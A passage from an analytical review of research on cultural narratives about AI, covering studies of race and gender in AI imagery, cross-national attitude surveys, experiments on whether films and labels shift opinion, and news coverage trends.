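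Cave and Dihal also suggested three harms. White machines could strengthen the prejudice that produced them by influencing who applies for jobs in AI and whom employers think suitable. Such machines could also place people of colour below machines in a social ranking. People already tend to trust automated recommendations too much, and Cave and Dihal "speculate" that they would trust them even more when the system seems White and the person it is judging is not. Finally, the public might worry mainly about White professionals losing their jobs, and less about marginalised groups that AI is likely to affect more.

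They had no experiment to support any of the three, and they concluded that the explanations and the harms needed further investigation. The University of Cambridge's announcement was less tentative, quoting Dihal as saying that systems seen as White "could have dangerous consequences for humans that are not". She said "could", but readers would not have learned from that sentence that the idea was a guess.

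The paper drew several replies. Quillette, a magazine often critical of the academic left, rejected the whole argument in *The White of the AI* (2021). The article's subtitle described the essence of AI as "the automation of mathematics and logic", not oppression. That describes the software fairly, but Cave and Dihal were writing about pictures and casting.

Park (2021) was more sympathetic in *More than Skin Deep*, calling for more work on how gender combines with race in the design and marketing of AI, and on the many ways in which machines can be White. A Terminator and a soothing voice assistant, for example, can both be portrayed as White but otherwise have little in common. Cave and Dihal answered in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, because White people and White-looking machines play all sorts of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped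 ones. This version of their argument is easier to check than the original, because someone could list the roles and count them.

### A hundred years of AI scientists

The Cambridge researchers did count how many AI makers in films were female. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues started with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. Barker writes in *How do you picture AI scientists?* that they used lists from publications such as *The Guardian*, *Science* and *Wired UK*, and counted only autonomous technology as AI. This definition included *Metropolis* and *The Terminator* but excluded Frankenstein's monster. They found AI in 142 of the films, and 86 of these showed or mentioned its makers. Of the 116 makers in those films, nine (8%) were female.

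Of the 116 makers, 88 are men, ten are male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and nine are companies run by men. The female makers are seven women, an alien in *Transformers: The Last Knight* and a company run by a female emoji in *The Emoji Movie*. Among the humans alone, women are seven out of 95, or 7%, so including the non-human makers hardly affects the result.

Cave and colleagues compared their 8% with the 22% of AI professionals worldwide who are women. The comparison is a little unfair because the 22% is a recent figure, while the 8% covers a century, and the field of AI had no name for the first third of that time. The earliest female maker in the sample is Frau Farbissina, who builds the "Fembots" in *Austin Powers* (1997), and six of the nine appear in films from 2013 to 2018. A comparison using only those years might show a smaller gap.

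The sample also reflects what large audiences watched rather than the full range of what film-makers produced. The heroine of *Conceiving Ada*, which came out in the same year as *Austin Powers*, isn't among the nine. This is a sensible choice for a study of influence, since a film that few people saw can't have put many women off computer science.

There were even fewer women among the directors. Two of the 142 films, *Jupiter Ascending* and *Captain Marvel*, had a female director, and each of these women co-directed with a man. The researchers classified directors by the gender they presented as when a film came out. Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who are trans women, therefore count as men for the *Matrix* films, and only Lana counts as a woman for *Jupiter Ascending*. If the researchers had counted both sisters as women throughout, the sample would have included several films directed only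 by women.

The researchers also classed 38 of the 116 AI makers in the films as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. A company produces the AI in 32 films and the armed forces in ten. In 19 films, a male creator builds a human-like AI to satisfy a wish of his own, such as replacing a dead relative, making an ideal lover or copying himself.

Because there are only nine female characters, counting one differently can noticeably change the findings about how films treat them. Cave and colleagues say that half are subordinate to a man, but they list five examples: three employees, a wife and a daughter. They count three who sacrifice themselves or whom the plot sacrifices, but their account of *Transcendence* describes a fourth, Evelyn Caster, who dies shutting down the AI her husband has become. In a blog post about the study, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) count four. These discrepancies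 affect the percentages for the women but not the main finding.

The researchers also argued that the shortage of female AI scientists on screen probably discourages women from entering the field. They had not tested this themselves, but they cited a survey in which 18% of 1,000 women named "perceptions" as the main thing putting women off working in technology, and research showing that women lose interest in fields that emphasise brilliance. They also cited the "Scully effect", named after Dana Scully, the scientist in the television series *The X-Files*. In a study for the Geena Davis Institute, which campaigns for better portrayals of women in the media, 63% of women working in science and technology said Scully had been a role model.

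The blog post restates this as a stronger claim, that 63% said Scully was "a reason they went into science". The women surveyed had already chosen science, so the survey can't show how many would have chosen something else without Scully. It is reasonable to think role models matter, but it is unknown how much these 86 films matter compared with schools, parents and employers.

### Other pictures and missing stories

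The Better Images of AI campaign offers a free library of pictures that anyone can use, to give editors an alternative to the white robot. Many of the pictures show the people, data and equipment involved in AI. The library helps journalists who are short of time, but its pictures still have to compete for clicks with familiar images of the Terminator.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), a group at York and Queen Mary University of London, asked what stories about AI were missing. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature and education. Sixteen did not identify as male. The experts complained that popular stories present AI either as a threat or as the solution to everything, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies. One said the world was going through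 a "story crisis". Chubb and colleagues put the phrase in their title but doubted it was accurate, since the problem seemed permanent.

The experts most wanted to hear more stories about ordinary uses of AI. One pointed out that AI was doing useful work in factories, farms and postal sorting, where neither storytellers nor the public spend much time. Over half wanted to hear more about AI in art and music, and others mentioned medicine, teaching, climate change and meditation. "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories", one said. But audiences want conflict, as the workshop participants had noted, and uses such as postal sorting offer little of it.

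The interviews show what some academics believe about stories, and Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they are not a study of the stories themselves. The interviewers also asked the experts to name dominant and missing narratives, which assumed that both existed. The experts' view of what was realistic has dated too. One dismissed the idea of AI replacing people as "absolute nonsense", because AI systems could only do narrow tasks. Just over two years later, the public could use ChatGPT to write essays, poems and computer code. AI replacing people, which experts in 2020 thought a distraction, may have become a reasonable subject for stories.

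Several interviewees asked who is included when people talk about what "we" want from AI. One described developers of self-driving cars as "five of us in a rented office in Silicon Valley", deciding for everyone whose lives the cars would change. The Cambridge team had already gone abroad to pursue the same question.

### Global AI Narratives

The 2018 report listed research on other regions first among the work still to be done, which led to Global AI Narratives (GAIN). In *Global AI Narratives (CFI, University of Cambridge)*, an early appeal for partners, the organisers said they wanted scholars around the world to collect their own cultures' stories about what AI is and what it should do. They argued that countries would have to cooperate to manage AI, and that to trust each other they would need to understand each other's views of it.

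The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence planned ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside the UK and North America, for science fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers and anthropologists. *Global AI Narratives*, Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of its grant, lists what else Cambridge promised: a report on each workshop for policymakers and the media, and academic publications including a book. It justifies the project on the grounds that public perceptions "will largely determine" how different regions develop, use and regulate AI. This is the strongest version of the project's causal claim, and the description presents it as a reason for doing the research, not as something the research would test.

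An early workshop took place in Tokyo on 12 September 2018, with Toshie Takahashi of Waseda University as the Japanese partner. For sub-Saharan Africa, Cambridge worked with South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council on three online workshops. The first was on African histories and philosophies of AI, according to *Global Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from CHR, a South African humanities centre whose professor Jane Taylor took part. The first workshop in Cambridge, by contrast, had discussed Hollywood films and European automata.

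This work led to the book *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023). According to its description, Hollywood dominates ideas about AI even outside the English-speaking world, and a "disproportionately white, male, US-based elite" shapes much of the technology. The chapters are organized by region, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says their material ranges from ancient philosophy to visual art and policy documents. This breadth helps readers discover unfamiliar ideas but makes comparison difficult, because a difference between a chapter on philosophy and a chapter on government strategy may come from the material rather than the region. Only three of the 25 chapters are free to read, which limits the audience for a book about neglected voices.

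The "Many Worlds of AI" conference continued the work in Cambridge in 2023, this time on ethics. According to *Many Worlds of AI Conference*, more than 100 people attended in person and more than 500 online, and the organisers put the talks on a free website searchable by country.

### Doraemon and the Terminator

The team's favourite example of a different tradition was Japan. In the Royal Society's 2018 report, they contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who is the usual picture of an intelligent machine in Japan. They also mentioned Mighty Atom (Astro Boy in English), the friendly robot hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968, and Tetsujin-28, a giant robot in a 1956 comic. Like Western stories, Japanese ones usually give AI a body, but the team thought Japanese stories portrayed it less often as a slave or servant and more often as a friend or a tool.

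Two of the experts whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed came close to saying that Japanese people like robots because they grew up with friendly fictional robots. One wondered how different attitudes would be if the first famous AI stories had been about the gentle robot WALL-E or "some of the Japanese AI characters who are generally not murderous". The other said that the fear of robots was a mainly Western European preoccupation going back to Greek myth, and that people in Japan don't share it.

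The idea that fiction shaped Japanese attitudes to robots has some merit. Astro Boy appeared decades before most people had met a real robot, so their opinions about robots must have come largely from stories or from more general beliefs. Doraemon has also been familiar to Japanese children for generations. If fiction influences attitudes at all, it should do so where a friendly character has been popular for that long.

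The comparison is weaker than it looks, however, because Doraemon is a character for children and *The Terminator* is a violent film for adults. British and American children have also had friendly robots, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, and Japanese adults have had darker stories, such as *Ghost in the Shell*, a thriller about hacked minds and artificial bodies. Tetsujin-28 works by remote control and has no will of its own, so it is doubtful whether it counts as an intelligent machine. Astro Boy's story begins darkly, with a scientist who builds him to replace his dead son, then sells him to a circus when he fails to grow. The story resembles the legend of Descartes's clockwork daughter, though it ends more happily for the machine.

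Neither the 2018 report nor the two interviewees gave figures for Japanese attitudes. Even if surveys showed that people in Japan worry less about AI, the stories might be a result of that attitude rather than its cause. Artists who live among people comfortable with robots will tend to draw likeable robots. People might also get used to robots because their country makes and uses a lot of them, rather than because of comics.

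Survey results from South Korea suggest that familiarity with technology could affect how people feel about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey that Google and the polling company Ipsos carried out in eight countries in July 2019. When asked what feelings AI brought to mind, only 14% of South Koreans expressed worry, compared with 30% to 33% of people in Australia, Canada and the United States. Kelley and colleagues connected this with South Korea's exposure to technology, including the highest density of robots in the world. This explanation doesn't depend on stories about friendly robots, such as Japan's Doraemon. Many respondents talked about smart homes and voice assistants.

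South Koreans weren't especially fond of AI either. Only 6% found it exciting, the lowest share among the eight countries, and 61% expected it to weaken personal relationships, the highest. They seem to have seen it as useful equipment. People who talk about Japan's love of robots often confuse liking robots with having little fear of them. The survey did not include Japan, so it can't settle the Japanese case. A better test would compare Japanese people who have read a lot of these comics with others of the same age who haven't.

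People can be optimistic about AI without a national tradition of friendly robots on screen. Nigeria is one of the world's largest film producers, but Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), a blogger's count of films and series about AI, included none from there. Nigerians were nonetheless among the most hopeful people in the Google and Ipsos survey. Only 4% thought AI would be mostly bad for society, the lowest figure in the survey, and 78% expected it to improve healthcare. A list of films may miss stories told in other ways, though, and the first African workshop set out to discuss histories and philosophies rather than films.

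### Attitudes in eight countries

Ipsos recruited the survey's 10,005 respondents from online panels. They could describe their feelings about AI in their own words, and coders sorted the answers into four groups. The first two columns below cover only respondents who had heard of AI, and the others cover everyone.

| Country | Mostly good for society | Mostly bad for society | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic |
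|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 18% | 14% | 17% | 9% | 31% | 22% |
| Canada | 20% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 33% | 21% |
| United States | 21% | 17% | 15% | 7% | 30% | 19% |
| South Korea | 23% | 8% | 6% | 19% | 14% | 38% |
| France | 18% | 14% | 10% | 11% | 31% | 20% |
| Brazil | 38% | 7% | 23% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| India | 51% | 8% | 36% | 18% | 9% | 24% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 4% | 25% | 11% | 11% | 19% |

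These figures seem at first to support the Cambridge team's argument. People in the three rich English-speaking countries, where the team had found the most alarming stories, were also among the most worried. Sci-fi Interfaces counted more AI stories from the United States than from anywhere else, four from India, and none from Brazil, Nigeria or South Korea. People in the countries that made few such stories were less worried.

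But France was as worried as the United States, and the clearest division in the table is between rich and poor countries. People in Brazil, India and Nigeria may have expected more from AI because they saw more room for improvement in hospitals and schools. They also watch foreign films, and one Brazilian respondent's fear that an AI would "become too autonomous and turn against us" could have come from a Hollywood film. When Kelley and colleagues asked where people had learned about AI, 40% mentioned films or television shows, slightly fewer than mentioned social media or television news.

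Some of the difference also comes from who answered. Online panels represent the general population quite well in rich countries, but in poorer ones they over-represent people in cities. The average respondent was 30 in India and 31 in Nigeria, compared with 43 or 44 in Australia, Canada, France and the United States. In India 70% of respondents were men. Kelley and colleagues also warned that members of Indian panels are unusually likely to give the answers they think researchers want, which is a reason for caution about the 51% who called AI mostly good.

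They also mention the World Risk Poll of 2019, which found a similar pattern, with people in Asia more favourable to AI than people in Western countries. Both surveys took place more than three years before ChatGPT was released, when most respondents had to judge AI by what they had heard about it. The results are therefore quite relevant to the influence of stories, but a poor guide to what people think now that they use AI themselves.

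### Differences within countries

The survey, the Japanese example and much of GAIN are open to the objection that describing how Japan or India sees AI treats millions of people as if they had read the same books and reacted in the same way. GAIN's organisers invited this criticism when they wrote that "different cultures see AI through very different lenses". Generalising in this way can create stereotypes, such as the robot-loving Japanese, even though the project set out to oppose them.

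The survey gives the objection a good deal of support. None of the four feelings came up in more than 38% of answers in any country. Excitement was most common in India, but almost two thirds of respondents there said nothing that the coders classed as excitement. One person in the United States answered the same question with "a little excitement and a little terror." The survey also missed people who would have needed Tamil or Hausa, and who may know different stories, because Ipsos offered it in English and Hindi in India and only in English in Nigeria.

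Age, work and health can divide people more sharply than nationality does. Chubb and colleagues interviewed an expert with very poor eyesight who was eager for self-driving cars. The expert's partner distrusted computers and hated the idea.

The Cambridge researchers said from the start that GAIN should look at neglected views within cultures as well as between them. The website for "Many Worlds of AI" lets visitors search by country, by themes such as Indigenous perspectives, or by groups such as designers and policymakers. Comparing countries is still useful, because governments regulate AI mainly at the national level, and national broadcasters and newspapers choose many of the stories that people in a country share. But these comparisons cannot show that the stories caused the attitudes, because the people in each country also differ in income, age and experience of technology.

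## Whether stories change what the public thinks of AI

Studying one country at a time avoids some of the problems of comparing nations. Researchers can ask people with similar lives which stories they know, or show a film to only some of them, and then compare their attitudes. The Cambridge project contributed "Scary Robots", a UK survey that Cave and colleagues published in 2019. It measured how people felt about common ideas of AI but not where those feelings came from, so nearly all the evidence on cause and effect comes from other teams.

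### The "Scary Robots" survey

The 1,078 respondents belonged to an online panel that the market research company GfK managed for the BBC, where Kate Coughlan worked. Cave and colleagues weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They asked further questions only of the 85% who had heard of AI, starting with how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 people who wrote an answer, 42% described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Thirty-six people wrote only a brief expression of alarm, such as "scary" or "creepy".

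Respondents then read eight one-sentence scenarios in random order, one for each hope and fear in Cave and Dihal's classification. They said whether they had come across each one in the media or in conversation. They also rated how they felt about it, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was, on a similar scale. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

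| Scenario | Recognised | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
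| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only Ease clearly pleased people. Immortality split them almost evenly, and the other six scenarios worried more people than they excited, including Dominance and Gratification, which Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. The worry about Dominance is easy to understand, because it involved smarter weapons. The result for Gratification surprised Cave and colleagues, because they had described a perfect friend who is always there to listen. They took it as support for the argument that the hopes are unstable, since respondents seemed to see the friend's bad side even in a cheerful description. That interpretation is reasonable, but people can dislike the idea of an artificial friend without expecting it to drive humans apart.

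Cave and colleagues went too far in concluding that most people in some places dislike something about even AI's supposed utopias. In their survey, only 30% of respondents were concerned about Gratification and 34% about Dominance.

Cave and colleagues also asked whether people felt able to influence how AI develops, and 62% said they did not. Some older respondents thought nobody would listen to them, and others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" The researchers suggested that the way stories portray AI research might contribute to this feeling, and proposed a study to test the idea. A simpler explanation is that the respondents were right, since few members of the public have any say in what AI companies build.

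People with less education and lower incomes were less familiar with the Uprising scenario than better-off respondents (39% recognised it, against 47%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because tabloids so often print the Terminator's picture, and it counts against the idea that newspapers spread the fear of powerful machines. Men recognised the scenario more often than women (48% against 39%), which they tentatively linked to science fiction's long history of catering to teenage boys.

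### Problems with the survey

Two of the scenarios overlapped. Obsolescence was supposed to be about work, but respondents read that AI might replace the need for humans in "jobs, relationships and socialising". Alienation was about preferring AI to human company, so someone who feared loneliness could have objected to both. Each scenario worried 51% of respondents. Cave and colleagues acknowledged the overlap as an oversight.

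Uprising had a similar problem, which they did not mention. The survey's sentence described how AI might make computers "more powerful than us" but did not mention them turning against people. Some of the 30% who thought the scenario likely may have expected the computers to remain obedient.

The statistics contain an error too. Cave and colleagues wrote that they reported results with "a p-value of 0.05 or higher". A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists, so researchers normally report results below 0.05. Taken literally, the rule would exclude the findings with the strongest evidence. This is almost certainly a typo, and it affects only the comparisons between groups, such as men and women. The published average scores are also odd. Gratification has an average of 6, slightly towards excitement, although nearly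 three times as many people were concerned as excited. Both figures can be right only if most of the people in the middle chose 6 or 7.

The bigger difficulty for the Cambridge argument is that only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, about 2% of those who wrote an answer. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is the term they were trying to explain, and two named *The Terminator*. People can absorb ideas from films without mentioning them, and Cave and colleagues said the number was too small to support any conclusion.

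The four scenarios that people recognised most often (Obsolescence, Ease, Uprising and Dominance) were also the four they thought most likely. This could be because hearing a story makes people believe it, or because journalists, screenwriters and friends talk most about things that already seem plausible. The recognition question also grouped films with news reports and conversations, so hearing about job losses from a colleague counted the same as seeing *WALL-E*. Cave and colleagues recommended interviewing members of the public about where their ideas came from.

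### Experiments with films, labels and chatbots

To find out whether a story changes minds, researchers have to assign it to people at random. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 people, with an average age of 21, to watch one of two little-known science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with his robot carer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, three journalists investigate a man who is building a time machine.

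The people who had seen the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what service robots are for. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and still 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot themselves or for their relatives. That difference was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, and chance could easily explain both.

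Appel and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the film had indirectly made robots more acceptable. Watching it raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that robot carers suited the participant's own principles, and each point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points on willingness.

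Random assignment supports only the first of those steps. The others are correlations, and a participant who liked robots before the experiment would probably score high on clarity, principles and willingness. The increase in clarity is also less impressive than it sounds, because one question was whether participants could name several chores a robot might do for an elderly person, and they had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do them.

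But the experiment doesn't prove that films have no effect on willingness, because with so few participants it could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. Appel and colleagues also chose a gentle film, and noted that one about a dangerous invention might have had a worse effect on attitudes. In an earlier experiment they describe, people who read a short story about a friendly robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it.

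Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested frightening stories instead. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to scare the public. Writing for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter described a survey of 1,000 Americans in which the phrase did not make people more hostile to the weapons. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, support for a ban was the same whether or not the question used the campaign's name. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had.

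Young and Carpenter also asked all respondents which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered this question before the ones about weapons, so that they would have killer robots in mind when they gave their opinion. The order made no significant difference overall. But people who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film question first.

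Young and Carpenter called the effect on these fans strong, but their article does not give its size. The finding comes from a small group and partly from a comparison that they could not randomise, because fans choose to watch the films. A list of titles is also a weak substitute for a story. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill. These are good objections that people could think of without having seen *The Terminator*.

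Pictures may affect opinion more than a label does. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, summarise an experiment that four of them had published the year before. They showed people either menacing fictional AIs, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films, or harmless helper robots. They paired the pictures with a text presenting AI either as a source of social progress or as a Pandora's box of dangers. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with the friendly robots and lowest among those who got the alarming text with the menacing ones. This experiment comes closest to what newspapers do when they put the Terminator above an article. It suggests that the picture matters most when it agrees with the text, which it often didn't in the articles about incremental advances that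 the BBC described.

The clearest effect comes from an experiment that used descriptions of a chatbot rather than fiction. *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* (Zewe) describes a 2023 study in which researchers at MIT and Arizona State University asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot cared about them, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to manipulate them. Whatever they were told, half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

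Afterwards, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice more highly. They wrote to it more warmly, it answered more warmly, and the conversation became more positive as it went on. MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* describes this in its abstract as a feedback loop whose long-term effects need further study. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

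One of the researchers, Ed Finn, had argued in *The New York Times* that stories about killer robots are dangerous because they influence people's decisions about AI. Young and Carpenter set out to test this. The chatbot experiment supports the more modest claim that what people hear about a particular machine affects how they treat it. But its participants heard a direct statement about the chatbot's motives just before they used it, apparently from people who would know. Film viewers get no such statement about the assistants on their phones. The frightening description was also the least convincing of the three, which weakens the case that frightening stories about AI are especially persuasive.

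### Science fiction viewers and other people

Surveys can cover many years of watching films, which no experiment can. Their weakness is that people choose what they watch. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011), computer scientists at Cambridge asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. They recruited almost half at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and the rest online. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative they were about robots. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

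Three of the films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, had a detectable effect individually, and all three have likeable robots. The films with threatening robots, including *The Terminator*, had no detectable effect in either direction. The obvious explanation, as Riek and colleagues noted, is that people interested in technology go to see films about robots. The result still makes it harder to believe that such films frighten most viewers.

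A similar pattern appears with technologies that don't exist yet. In a survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched science fiction more often were more supportive of developing a way to upload human minds to computers. Each step up in viewing, such as from a few times a month to a few times a week, went with about 0.3 points more support on a five-point scale. Some of the best-known stories about uploading are horrifying, such as the *Black Mirror* episode in which a man keeps uploaded minds as slaves. Either these stories made the idea attractive anyway, or people who already liked such ideas watched more science fiction.

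In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 where they got information about AI. About as many people named entertainment (560) as news (572), and many named both. Those who relied on entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world.

People's views of AI did differ depending on whether they thought films and series showed it realistically. Of those who thought so, 24% believed AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who didn't. The first group was also more willing to imagine an emotional relationship with an AI and more optimistic about AI's future. Nader and colleagues could not tell which belief came first, since someone who already thinks a takeover is possible will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic than someone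 who thinks it absurd. The greater optimism also doesn't fit the simple explanation that believing films makes people afraid.

Brewer and colleagues' survey is the best of the surveys because they interviewed the same people twice. They questioned a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again in the autumn. This let them test whether watching science fiction was related to how people's support for AI changed over the six months, as well as to their initial support. Overall, how often people watched science fiction had no significant relation to either.

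News had a small effect. People who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI than those who seldom did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Brewer and colleagues also found that the effect of science fiction depended on people's other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans ended up more supportive than non-viewers (predicted scores of 2.89 and 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4). But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family ended up much less supportive than fans who never did (1.77 against 2.65).

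Brewer and colleagues had predicted the combination with news, because they expected hopeful reporting to help fans see frightening films as exaggerated. They had not predicted the direction of the result for conversation, and suggested afterwards that menacing AIs are more fun to talk about. Both effects may be real, but they are small. Together with a third combination, of news and conversation, they raised the explained share of the variation in attitudes from 48.5% to 49.3%.

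In the March interviews, Brewer and colleagues also asked what came to mind first when people thought of AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers, far more often than in the UK survey, probably because the UK survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, which calls for an explanation rather than a first association. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more hostile to AI than anyone else.

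Stories could still have shaped public opinion despite these mostly negative results. Nearly everyone in Britain and America knows the story of the machine that turns on its makers, including people who never watch science fiction. If the story has affected everyone, comparing heavy viewers with light viewers will not reveal its effect, and showing people one more film in a laboratory will not add much to it. This is probably the strongest defence of the Cambridge team's claim, but it also makes the claim very difficult to test, because researchers would need people who had never heard the story.

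### What people imagine and what they expect

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would happen. A survey with questions only about fear or support cannot show the difference between what people imagine and what they expect.

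Students easily described bad futures, such as wars against robots and dictatorships of machines. About a third of them just named a film ("Like the Matrix!") and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were either short and vague or close to the present, with better healthcare, voice-controlled homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and blame it on a shortage of hopeful stories for people to draw on.

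Most students doubted that the films showed what would really happen. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was completely unrealistic. The rest typically saw some truth in it but a lot of exaggeration, and put the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

The interviews also support the idea that the stories reach people who avoid them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them still referred to it.

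This helps explain why people often mention films when they talk about AI, even though the films' influence is hard to detect in opinion polls. People can use a film as an example without believing it. The Cambridge team's argument depends on stories also changing what people expect, because a voter who can picture a robot war but doesn't expect one has no reason to demand laws against it. Vicsek and Pinter argue that the gap still matters politically, since people are unlikely to work towards a future they cannot describe.

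It is less certain that films created the gap. People may find disasters easier to describe than contentment whatever they have watched, for the same reason that screenwriters do. The question also made borrowing from films likely, since a student with a minute to invent a terrible future with robots will naturally use one they have seen. Researchers could test the film explanation by giving some people a detailed hopeful story first and seeing whether they then imagine better futures of their own instead of repeating the one they read.

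### How frightening the news is

The Cambridge team worried about the press as well as fiction. If most reporting on AI were alarming, people could pick up fears from newspapers even if they ignored films. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, checked how alarming the coverage was in *The New York Times*. They searched all of its articles from 1986 to 2016, over three million, and found more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph and judged whether it was relevant, how optimistic it was, and which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed.

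Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, and both kinds increased when coverage of AI grew sharply after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned fears of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. But such fears were still rare, and the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years. Even that figure is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on articles about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

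The examples they quote suggest that scientists and businesspeople contributed more to the increase than film-makers did. One is a 2009 report on computer scientists who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had himself co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI that year. Another, from 2015, is about the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

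Brewer and colleagues found a similar balance in a wider range of American media. They examined 114 stories about AI from March to October 2020, in two newspapers and on six television networks. Of these, 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. They also cite earlier studies of the American press that came to the same conclusion.

The premise that most coverage is frightening is wrong, at least for the text of American news before ChatGPT. It could still be true of pictures, which neither team analysed, and of British tabloids, which the Cambridge researchers had most in mind. A positive article about a medical scanner may appear under a picture of a red-eyed robot, and many people see only the picture and the headline.

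The American public was also more pessimistic about AI than the news media were. When Brewer and colleagues asked people for their first thoughts about AI, 13% described dangers and 9% described benefits, the reverse of the balance in the media. Science fiction doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people who watched a lot of it were no more likely than others to mention dangers. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both dangers and benefits. Only 56 of the 1,936 respondents, or 3%, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Others mentioned surveillance and losing their jobs, which people could easily worry about without having seen a film about AI.

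### Opinion since people began using AI

When Cave and colleagues carried out their survey, 11% of respondents had never heard of AI. By 2024 practically everyone in Britain had, according to the government's annual survey, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). The more than 5,000 people who took part were less enthusiastic about AI than the minister for AI, Feryal Clark, whose foreword to the report refers to its "unparalleled potential". Civil Service World reported in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024) that concerns dominated public perceptions and that opinion was split on whether AI would be good or bad for individuals and society.

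Since then, some of the concern has shifted to the government. In a June 2026 survey of 2,000 UK adults, 49% said ministers were not moving fast enough to prepare the country for large-scale technological change. This concern is quite different from the scenarios in "Scary Robots". People who want faster preparation may be worried about AI, eager to benefit from it, or both.

In the United States, 49% of the people Nader and colleagues surveyed in 2020 were optimistic about the future of AI and 20% were pessimistic. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) found the public less hopeful. It compared the views of 330 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, with interviews that *Time* magazine had conducted with 100 influential people in AI. The public worried about AI getting out of control and saw only a few benefits,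 while the influential people saw many and talked more about regulation.

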